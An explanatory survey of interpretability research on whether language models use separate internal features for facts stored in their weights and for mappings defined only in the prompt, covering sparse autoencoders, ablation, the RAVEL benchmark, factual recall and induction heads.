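# Do language models keep stored facts and mappings given in the prompt in separate internal features?

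## What would it mean for stored facts and mappings given in the prompt to be separate?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. The information it uses to complete a sentence correctly can come from its weights or from the prompt. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. An association held in them, such as which country a city belongs to, is a *stored fact* (some papers say parametric knowledge). A rule or pairing that only the current prompt defines is a *prompt-local mapping*. A model that applies one is doing *in-context learning*, which means performing a task from examples or rules in the prompt with no change to its weights.

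Four prompts show the two sources alone, together and in conflict. The first three come from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the small open model Gemma-2-2B.

- "The city of Paris is located in the country of" should continue with *France*. The prompt never mentions France, so the weights must supply it.
- Several worked examples state that every storpist is a stopin. Then comes "Siomdu is a storpist. Every storpist is a", and the answer is *stopin*. The words are invented, so only the prompt can supply the pairing.
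- A list pairs English words with German ones (chair with *Stuhl*, ring with *Ring*) and ends with "apple" and a gap. The answer is *Apfel*. The list sets the task, and the German word comes from training.
- "The capital of France is Lyon. The capital of France is" has two candidate answers. The prompt supports *Lyon* and the weights support *Paris*, which makes it a case of *knowledge conflict*.

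*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta et al., 2025) uses a harder version of the last prompt, in which Canada and Germany hypothetically switch capitals. The prompt states that Canada's capital is then Berlin and stops before naming Germany's. The answer, Ottawa, does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it and has to apply a rule from the prompt to a fact stored in its weights.

Whether a model uses separate machinery for the Paris prompt and the storpist prompt depends on what counts as a piece of machinery and what "separate" means.

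### The parts of the model, and how researchers intervene on them

A model processes its prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it holds a vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The input to any component is therefore the sum of what earlier components added. These components are *attention heads*, which carry information from one position to another, and *feed-forward layers*, also called MLPs, which work within a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities for the next token.

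Both prompts need attention to carry information from earlier in the text to the position where the model produces its answer. *Stopin* appears earlier in the storpist prompt, and "Paris" comes several tokens before the model must produce *France*. So the difference between the two abilities can't be that one uses attention heads and the other doesn't.

Researchers learn which parts of a model matter by removing them and observing the effect, a method called *ablation*. The simplest version sets a component's output to zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that real activations are seldom zero. Performance may then drop because the resulting state is unusual, even if the component is unimportant. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset disturbs the model less. Ablating a part shows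 only whether it is necessary. To show that a set of parts is sufficient, researchers have to ablate everything outside the set and check that the ability survives.

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run. For example, an experimenter could run the model on the Paris prompt and on the same sentence about Tokyo, then copy part of the Tokyo state into the Paris run. If the model now completes the Paris sentence with *Japan*, that part carried the country. If copying the same part doesn't change the model's answers about Paris's language and continent, that part carried little besides the country.

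### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are awkward units for this question, because many of them are *polysemantic*: they take part in several unrelated jobs. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on vectors from inside the model, in the hope of finding better units. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an encoder turns a vector $x$ of length $D$ into a list $z$ of length $M$, usually much longer, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

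$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the vector. The second measures the total size of the entries in $z$, so training drives most of them to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. TopK SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest entries.

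Each entry of the dictionary is a *feature* (called a "latent" in some papers). It has an activation, the number $z_j$, and a direction $d_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature from a concept, which is a characteristic we can describe in words. A label such as "the Paris feature" is a hypothesis that the feature's activation tracks one concept.

A toy case with two-number vectors and three features shows the mechanics. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Let the rows of the encoder be $(1, -0.75)$, $(0, 1.25)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, with an encoder bias of $-0.1$ for every feature and all other biases at zero. The vector $x = (3.6, 0.8)$ then gives

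$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3.0 - 0.1) = 2.9, \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.0 - 0.1) = 0.9, \quad z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2.4 - 0.1) = 0 .$$

The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = 2.9\,d_1 + 0.9\,d_2 = (3.44, 0.72)$, which misses $x$ by $(0.16, 0.08)$. Setting $z_2$ to zero removes feature 2, and decoding again gives $(2.9, 0)$, a change of $-0.9\,d_2 = (-0.54, -0.72)$.

The experimenter then puts the altered vector back into the model and lets the remaining layers run. To keep the SAE's own error from affecting the result, Hoang and colleagues use two methods. When they measure changes in logits, they compare the altered run with one that received the full reconstruction, which is $(3.44, 0.72)$ in the toy case. When they measure accuracy, they add the error back to the altered vector, which gives $(3.06, 0.08)$.

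### Four senses of "separate"

Two abilities inside a network could be separate in at least four senses. These run roughly from weak to strong, based on how much each would help someone understand or change one ability while leaving the other alone.

1. *Separate locations.* Different layers or different heads do the work.
2. *Separate features.* The SAE features involved in one ability and those involved in the other have no members in common.
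3. *Double dissociation.* Removing set A harms only ability A, and removing set B harms only ability B.
4. *Separate effects.* The features behind the two abilities change the model's output in different kinds of ways.

According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026), double dissociation comes from neuroscience, where it is the gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery. In practice, whether an ablation impairs only one function is a matter of degree. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating task-selective neurons in six models cut accuracy by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same cognitive domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. Most readers would accept that as a dissociation, even though accuracy also fell slightly in the other domains.

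The idea of separate effects needs a formula. Let $\phi^{(c)}$ stand for the rest of the model, which takes a vector inserted at some layer in context $c$ and returns logits. In simplified form, the effect of removing feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}(\hat{x} - z_j d_j) - \phi^{(c)}(\hat{x}) .$$

Removing feature $j$ always causes a change along the same line, $-z_j d_j$, at the point of removal, but the effect on the logits depends on the later layers and the rest of the prompt. For example, removing one feature could lower the logit for *France* every time, while removing a feature that supports copying could lower the logit for *apple* in one prompt and *car* in the next. Two groups of features that differed in this way would have separate effects, even if both groups mattered equally for accuracy.

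None of the first three senses implies either of the others, so the ranking is not an order of logical implication.

Different locations in a model can write the same feature, and one location can write many features. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an attention head in layer 5 and a later feed-forward layer can both add to it along the same direction. An SAE that reads the stream after both of them registers a single feature. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the top ten features of each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Two abilities could therefore use entirely different features but depend on the same heads.

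Neither separate locations nor separate features guarantee a double dissociation, because networks contain backup components. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with *Sally*. To stop the copying, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head compensates. In such a model, ablating exactly the components that normally do the copying can leave the ability unharmed. Conversely, an ablation can leave the residual stream in such an unusual state that both abilities suffer.

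Counting the parts that two mechanisms share can also give a different result from testing what those parts can do. Hanna and colleagues looked for *circuits*, the smallest sub-networks that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task, in five models and ten tasks. Half the tasks concerned linguistic form, such as grammar, and half concerned uses of language, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for form shared few parts with circuits for use. They also shared few parts with one another, so overlap gave no sign of a common mechanism for form. Yet a circuit for one form task performed other form tasks better than it performed use tasks.

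A double dissociation also doesn't establish that two tasks use separate locations or features. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with a tanh activation function, ablating groups of individual units produced a double-dissociation score of 0.00. After a learned linear change of coordinates, ablating two subspaces of the same activity raised the score to 0.47. Ablation could therefore impair the two tasks separately even though they shared units. Their evidence for language models is weaker because they examined which sentences lie close together in each subspace but didn't ablate anything.

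Recall and the invented mapping can dissociate perfectly even if they share a feature. Suppose that recall uses features 1, 2 and 9, and that the mapping uses 3, 4 and 9. Removing 1 and 2 harms only recall, and removing 3 and 4 harms only the mapping.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a double dissociation shows that a system has separate components. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning and has no separable components. Damaging it still produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain that both kinds of word use the network's recurrent and feed-forward connections, but concrete words depend more on the recurrent ones because their meanings are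 richer, while abstract words depend more on the feed-forward ones.

McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network on English past tenses, and the intact network got all of them right. When 80% of its connections were removed before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. When the regular ending was missing from 60% of its training examples, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right.

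These networks are tiny, and the past-tense impairments were applied during learning, whereas SAE ablations are applied to a trained model. The deficits are also relative, so a strict reading of "harms only" would exclude most of them. But language-model results are also a matter of degree, and the warning still applies. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* goes further and attributes the apparent dissociations in its own single-route network to the tails of a bell curve of performance. If that can happen, one crossed pair of lesions may be due to chance, and a convincing study needs many random removals of the same size for comparison. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which lesions current transformers, treats the resulting pattern of errors as a stress test of the model and draws no conclusion about what a component normally does in isolation.

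### Source and role

The Paris and storpist prompts differ in the *source* of the information needed to answer them, which is the model's weights for Paris and the prompt itself for storpist. The features involved may also differ in *role*. A feature can represent particular content, such as Texas or the name Sally, or help carry out an operation, such as copying a word or naming the capital of whatever place the sentence is about.

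All four combinations of these distinctions seem to occur, so it would probably be a mistake to assume that the weights supply contents while the prompt calls for operations. The table is an interpretation, since the papers that describe these features don't sort them this way. "Source" refers to where the answer comes from, not where the feature comes from, because training produces every feature, including one that is active only during copying.

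| Source of the answer | The feature stands for a content | The feature serves an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | "Texas", active on a prompt that mentions only Dallas | "say a capital", active on the same prompt |
| Prompt | "say Sally", active after an earlier "Aunt Sally" | "last token was Aunt", which marks the word to copy |

The examples in the upper row come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with *Austin*. The prompt contains neither Texas nor Austin, so the weights supply both. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.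 The model can evidently represent content and operation separately even when the prompt defines no mapping. This evidence calls for caution because the features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's feed-forward layers, and because the example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

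Both features in the lower row come from the Aunt Sally prompt. The "Say Sally" feature promotes one name and is active because of the prompt. The "last token was Aunt" feature is active on the first "Sally" and marks it as the token after "Aunt", which a later attention head can match. This feature fits its cell imperfectly because its label still includes a particular word, while a pure operation feature would be active whatever the word was.

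Such features may not be the main way that models copy. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features such as "'board' is next by induction", where *induction* means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. The prompt determines when the "board" feature is active, but the feature always predicts "board". A task that looks like pure copying can therefore rely partly on features with fixed content, so one can't infer a feature's role from the task in which it appears.

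Hoang and colleagues take their terms for role from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer records where data can be found. A *value-like* feature is tied to fixed information, such as the concept of Paris, across contexts. A *pointer-like* feature is tied to an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying or lookup. These definitions separate features by role (the columns of the table), but the tasks that Hoang and colleagues use to find examples also differ by source (the rows). The value-like features come from city-and-country prompts and the pointer-like features from copying and invented-rule prompts, with translation as a mixed case. If the two groups of features don't overlap, the cause could therefore be role, source or both.

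A test of role alone would stay within one row, as the Dallas prompt does. A test of source alone would stay within one column, for example by comparing the features for France on the Paris prompt with those on a prompt that says an invented town is in France and then asks for the town's country. If the same features for France were active in both, they would be value-like features used for a prompt-local mapping.

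## How do models recall a factual attribute, and do single features carry it?

A language model can usually give the country, language and continent of Paris. To continue "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with *France*, the model has to get from the city's name to one particular attribute. How it does this affects where to look for a feature that carries the attribute, and what such a feature could be.

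### From the name to the attribute

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) divide recall into three steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (*Apple*).

Recall starts at the last token of the subject, where early feed-forward layers add a wide range of information about the subject to the residual stream. A token's vector can draw only on the text up to that token, so in the Paris prompt the vector at "Paris" can't depend on the later word "country" and has to hold many attributes at once. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into scores for words, took the top 50, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about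 the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man" the top words included *Marvel*, *Ultron* and *Stark*. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this position in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found this by preventing the last token from attending to chosen positions over a window of several layers. Blocking the words outside the subject in earlier layers lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, while blocking the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. So the relation arrives before the information about the subject.

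In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's final answer was the top-scoring word in at least one attention layer's update to the last position, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. At extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when words were scored using the subject's vector, so the heads do more than copy a word that already ranks high. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights mapped the subject's name to the answer.

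The stored fact is therefore spread over at least two places, the feed-forward layers that enrich the subject and the heads that extract the answer. Converting vectors into word scores is an approximation and is least reliable in early layers. The blocking experiments don't depend on this conversion, so the evidence for the order of the steps is stronger than the evidence for what the vectors contain.

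Later work has changed this account mainly by showing that the roles of feed-forward and attention layers vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 models. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, as the 2023 account predicts, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models. The same was true of a DeepSeek model, but it was distilled from Qwen, so it is hardly an independent case. The Qwen result also depends on the method. Restoring the early attention layers in a run with a corrupted subject recovered the answer, but corrupting only those layers had little effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that the corruption had not properly suppressed attention, and they found the expected effect when they zeroed the output of whole groups of layers. *Summing Up the Facts*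 (2024) describes the mechanisms of recall as additive, with separate contributions that sum to favour the answer. If so, there may be no single step at which the model looks up the fact.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

If the vector at "Paris" holds the country, the language and the continent, an SAE might give each its own features. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with interchange interventions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the test for SAEs, with the following steps.

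1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a city" and record the SAE activations at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" and record the activations at "Paris".
3. Overwrite some of the Paris activations with the Tokyo values, decode the result and resume the run from there. The model should now answer *Japan*.
4. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak the language". The model should still answer *French*.

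The *cause* score measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the *isolation* score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. Their average is the disentanglement score.

The difficult part is choosing which activations to overwrite, since a dictionary can have 65,000 features. Researchers learn the choice with a *binary mask*. The mask has one trainable number $m_j$ for each feature, and the new activations are

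$$z = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot z_{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot z_{\text{Tokyo}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts only $m$, with the model and the SAE fixed. It rewards a high probability for *Japan* on the country prompt and for *French* on the language prompt. The temperature $T$ falls during training, which pushes each feature's weight toward 0 or 1. For example, $m_j = 2$ gives a weight of 0.88 when $T = 1$ and almost exactly 1 when $T = 0.1$.

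Suppose an SAE had only four features, with activations $(5, 2, 0, 1)$ at "Paris" and $(0, 2, 4, 3)$ at "Tokyo". A finished mask of $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ would produce $(0, 2, 4, 1)$, switching feature 1 off and feature 3 on while leaving the other two at their "Paris" values. If the test succeeded, one might label feature 1 "France" and feature 3 "Japan".

The mask has to work for every pair of cities in the dataset, so it must cover the features for all their countries. At best, RAVEL can therefore find a set of features for the attribute *country*, but not a feature for the fact that Paris is in France.

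### Results for sparse autoencoders

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the test to four public SAEs: one from OpenAI, one from Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo. They used 40 cities for which GPT-2 Small gave the right country and continent after five worked examples.

They also ran the test on two other kinds of unit. As a baseline, they trained a mask on neurons, here meaning the individual entries of the residual-stream vector. As an upper reference point, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a rotation of the vector and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. DAS has an advantage over an SAE trained on general text because its rotation is trained to make the swaps succeed.

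The table gives percentages for swaps that should change the country and keep the continent.

| Units that the mask selects from | Country changed, layer 1 | Continent kept, layer 1 | Average, layer 1 | Average, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
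| Apollo SAE, end-to-end and downstream | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

An intervention that changed nothing would score about 50, because it would always keep the continent and almost never change the country. The SAE results are poor by that standard. The OpenAI SAE reliably changes the country but fails to preserve the continent about half the time. Some of the other scores are low because the SAE's reconstruction damages recall even before any swap. With the Bloom SAE's layer-1 reconstruction in place, GPT-2 Small got only 56% of the answers right.

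The DAS result shows that the country and the continent occupy separable directions in the vector, but the SAEs don't divide the vector along those directions. For the OpenAI SAE at layer 1, the country mask swapped 1.5% of the dictionary and left another 0.6% active and unswapped. The intervention thus replaced roughly 70% of the active features, rather than a single feature for the country.

Chaudhary and Geiger drew the training and test swaps from the same 40 cities, so DAS may have partly fitted those particular cities. A successful swap also has to make the model place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe. Because a country nearly always determines the continent, there is little reason for the model to represent the two separately.

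In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues moved the test to layer 12 of a stronger model, Gemma-2-2B. They used 500 entities and 90 prompt templates, and added the language of cities and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A supervised method that combines DAS with a mask scored 0.87. Among SAEs with ordinary levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together, scored best. SAE scores tended to be higher when more than 400 features were active per token, although researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strict sparsity makes each active feature represent several concepts. If so, the sparsity that makes an SAE easy to interpret also makes its features worse at separating attributes.

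Scores have changed little since. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a score of 0.706 and a cause score of 0.676 for a widely used 65,000-feature SAE at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Five repetitions with different random seeds differed by about 0.001, so the gap to 0.87 isn't noise. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE trained on rescaled activations from that layer. End-to-end training, which the Apollo SAEs use, again lowered RAVEL scores in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025).

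In Llama-3.1 8B, SAEs also fail to beat simpler units. On country swaps in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), the SAE reached at most 57.6 in any layer, the binary-mask baseline reached 60.4, and a method that works with regions of activation space instead of single directions reached 63.0. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found the same order on four tasks that don't involve city facts: DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries to a later competition on that benchmark improved substantially when they used non-linear methods. Part of the problem may therefore be the assumption that each attribute corresponds to a fixed set of directions.

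A control experiment casts more doubt on what an SAE's score of 0.7 means. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one part of each SAE, such as the feature directions, at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. Mask training can evidently select a working set from more than 70,000 features even when their directions don't correspond to recognizable concepts such as "France" or "Japan".

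So success on RAVEL doesn't prove that trained features are meaningful, though they may still be. Chanin also couldn't check the benchmark against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model, whose true features are unknown. Hoang and colleagues use RAVEL to select features in Gemma-2-2B, so the same caution applies to their value-like features.

### Features for places and for familiar names

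Case studies give a more favourable picture. Researchers inspect the texts on which a feature is active and label it before they intervene, rather than training a mask to find whatever works. Lindsey and colleagues had labelled a group of features "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. To test the label, they ran the same prompt about Oakland, which is in California, and identified the "California" features. They then suppressed the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered *Sacramento*.

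The swap is more informative than suppression alone. Suppressing "Texas" could ruin the answer in many ways, but the model can reach *Sacramento* only if later layers treat the inserted features as a state and look up its capital. The swap also shows that the features are reusable, since activity recorded on one prompt worked in another. But when Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to intervene much more strongly to change the answer.

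They swapped a hand-assembled group of features rather than a single feature. They also found a "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step route, so the Texas group carries only part of the recall.

The "say a capital" features on the same prompt help the model operate on stored facts without needing a rule in the prompt. In this respect they resemble a task vector, an internal vector that makes a model perform a task without examples.

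Other features track whether the model has any information about a name. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it declined to answer because it had no record of him. They traced the refusal to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the refusal, and the model said *Basketball*. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown entities with SAEs, so the result doesn't depend on Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder.

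These recognition features influence whether the model answers from its weights, but they don't contain the answer and can be active even when it is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he didn't write. Known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led the model to refuse. However, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't produce a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also had to intervene at strengths well above the features' normal activity, and they take this as a sign that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

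### One fact, several question formats

The Texas features suggest that the model uses one representation of the state for any question that needs it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) challenge the idea that a model's weights store facts in this shared way. They examined whether a model uses the same parameters to recall a fact when it answers an open question, fills in a blank, picks from multiple choices or judges a statement true or false.

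Part of Elhelo and colleagues' evidence comes from following 230 facts in six formats through 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved during training. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should be able to retrieve it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, the model could not retrieve the fact in the new format when it should have been able to. The figure was 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. These numbers depend on the threshold for counting a format as learned, which was retrieving a quarter of the facts in it. A model at that level may miss a fact because it is still bad at the format itself, such as multiple choice.

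They then looked for the parameters themselves in four finished models. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask over neurons and attention heads. They didn't use SAE features. The training objective was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}} .$$

Each of the first three terms corresponds to a different test, and the last keeps the selected set small. The results below are from OLMo-2-7B, for the official languages of 22 countries, on wordings that weren't used to train the masks.

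- *Necessity.* Zeroing the selected parts should make the model fail on this fact in this format. Accuracy fell by 29–89%, depending on the format.
- *Sufficiency.* Elhelo and colleagues replaced the country's name with meaningless letters, then restored only the selected parts to their activity on the intact prompt. This recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy.
- *Specificity.* Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. Zeroing the selected parts changed accuracy in those cases by at most 8%.

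The other models and relations gave a similar pattern, though necessity was sometimes weak, with drops ranging from 10% to 93% in Gemma-2-27B. Separation was also cleaner for formats in which the model produces the answer than for formats in which it chooses or judges one. Elhelo and colleagues computed an entanglement score, which is zero when an ablation destroys its target and nothing else. It averaged 0.11 for the formats that produce an answer and 0.21 for the others.

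Reasoning step by step made the model less dependent on any one set of parts. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, zeroing the parts for the tested format cut accuracy by 20–72% for direct answers but by only 12–30% for answers with written reasoning. Zeroing the parts for *other* formats affected written reasoning more than direct answers. The most damaging of these removals cut accuracy by 11–31% with written reasoning, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. Written reasoning apparently lets the model recall the same fact in several ways.

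These results establish that a model can lose a fact in one format and keep it in another, but they are weaker evidence that it stores the fact separately for each format. The specificity term penalizes any part whose removal harms several formats, so the masks would tend to leave out a shared store even if one existed. The sufficiency test doesn't rule out a shared store either, because it restores activations and not weights. Suppose that early layers enrich "France" in the same way for every format, and that separate later parts deliver the answer to multiple-choice and open questions. Restoring the later parts' activations would then bring back the answer, even though it came from the shared layers. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that their selected parts need not encode the whole fact, and that they haven't counted how many sets of parts could support it.

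On that reading, formats would share the enrichment step but differ in the extraction step, which would reconcile their findings with the three-step account. It would also fit the Texas swap, because different weights can write to or read from the same feature in the residual stream.

### Is "the feature for a fact" well defined?

A fact links a subject, a relation and an object, and each feature in these experiments represents at most one of the three. Features for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital can all be active on one prompt, but none of them represents the fact that Dallas is in Texas. That association is stored in the weights that activate the Texas feature when "Dallas" appears in the prompt, and it remains there after the activation ends.

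Ablating such a feature therefore affects more than one fact. Without its Texas features, the model would presumably also do worse on questions about Houston and on prompts that mention Texas outright, and removing its Dallas features would also remove the city's other attributes.

A narrower notion can be clearly defined as the set of features for which swapping them changes an attribute such as *country* but leaves other attributes alone. This set depends on several of the experimenter's choices.

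- *Layer and position.* In GPT-2 Small, even DAS did worse at the city token after layer 7, because by then the model was moving the information elsewhere.
- *Dictionary.* At layer 1 of that model, the OpenAI SAE scored 73 and the Bloom SAE 43 on the same vectors.
- *Competing attributes.* A set that changes the country without changing the continent may still change the language, if nobody included language in the test.
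- *Question format.* The weights that matter differ between formats, and the features might too. One could check by training a mask on sentence completions and applying it to multiple-choice questions. If the swap still turned *France* into *Japan*, the formats would share features despite depending on different weights.

The evidence supports features, usually in groups, for the concepts that make up facts. It is stronger for cases inspected by hand, such as Texas, than for attributes in general. A value-like feature represents France, for example, rather than the fact that Paris is in France, so a prompt that mentions France could activate it just as a prompt that mentions only Paris could.

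## How do models apply a mapping that only the prompt defines?

The simplest mechanism that researchers have found for applying a pairing from the prompt repeats whatever followed a word the last time it appeared.

### Copying what came next

After the random words "violin cactus ladder violin", a model can predict "cactus" because that word followed "violin" earlier in the prompt, even though training gave it no reason to expect the pairing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes this kind of prediction to attention heads called *induction heads*. An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, and the pair works in three steps.

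1. *Mark.* At "cactus", the earlier head attends one position back and adds information about "violin" to the residual stream. The vector at "cactus" now records which token came before it.
2. *Match.* At the second "violin", the induction head attends to the position that carries this mark, which is "cactus".
3. *Copy.* The induction head adds information about "cactus" to the last position, which raises the logit for *cactus*.

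The "last token was Aunt" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like a trace of the first step. Two layers are necessary because "cactus" and the second "violin" share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. That paper's toy model learned to label items from earlier item–label pairs with two attention heads and no feed-forward layers, whereas many models rely heavily on feed-forward layers to recall stored facts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

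To find induction heads in a large model, researchers give it random text that repeats. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, used 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again. Position 33 then repeats position 1, and an induction head there should attend to position 2. If $P_{i,j}$ is the share of a head's attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$, the head's score is

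$$s = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=33}^{64} P_{i,\,i-31} .$$

A head that did nothing else would score 1.

Models can also copy words by their meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found some induction heads that copy single tokens and others that copy whole words as concepts. Models need the token-level heads to copy nonsense and the concept-level heads to translate words. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model can therefore use stored knowledge about words even when its task is only to repeat them.

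The storpist prompt ends in "a", and earlier in the text "a" comes before both "storpist" and "stopin", so matching a single token isn't enough. To answer *stopin*, the model must also consider which word the sentence is about.

### Finding the right pair among several

*Binding* means keeping track of which items belong together. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt with first proposing, in 2023, that models attach a shared tag to these items. Later studies suggested that the tag is the order in which the pairs appear. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger argue that order alone works only for short lists and that models combine three mechanisms.

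- The *positional* mechanism works out that the question concerns, say, the fourth pair, and returns the answer from that pair.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the name in the question to find the pair that contains it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer's own token, which an earlier step has already found.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with questions such as "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea". The vector at "Tim" can't contain information about the later word "tea", so the model can't search for a name whose vector contains that information and has to identify Tim another way.

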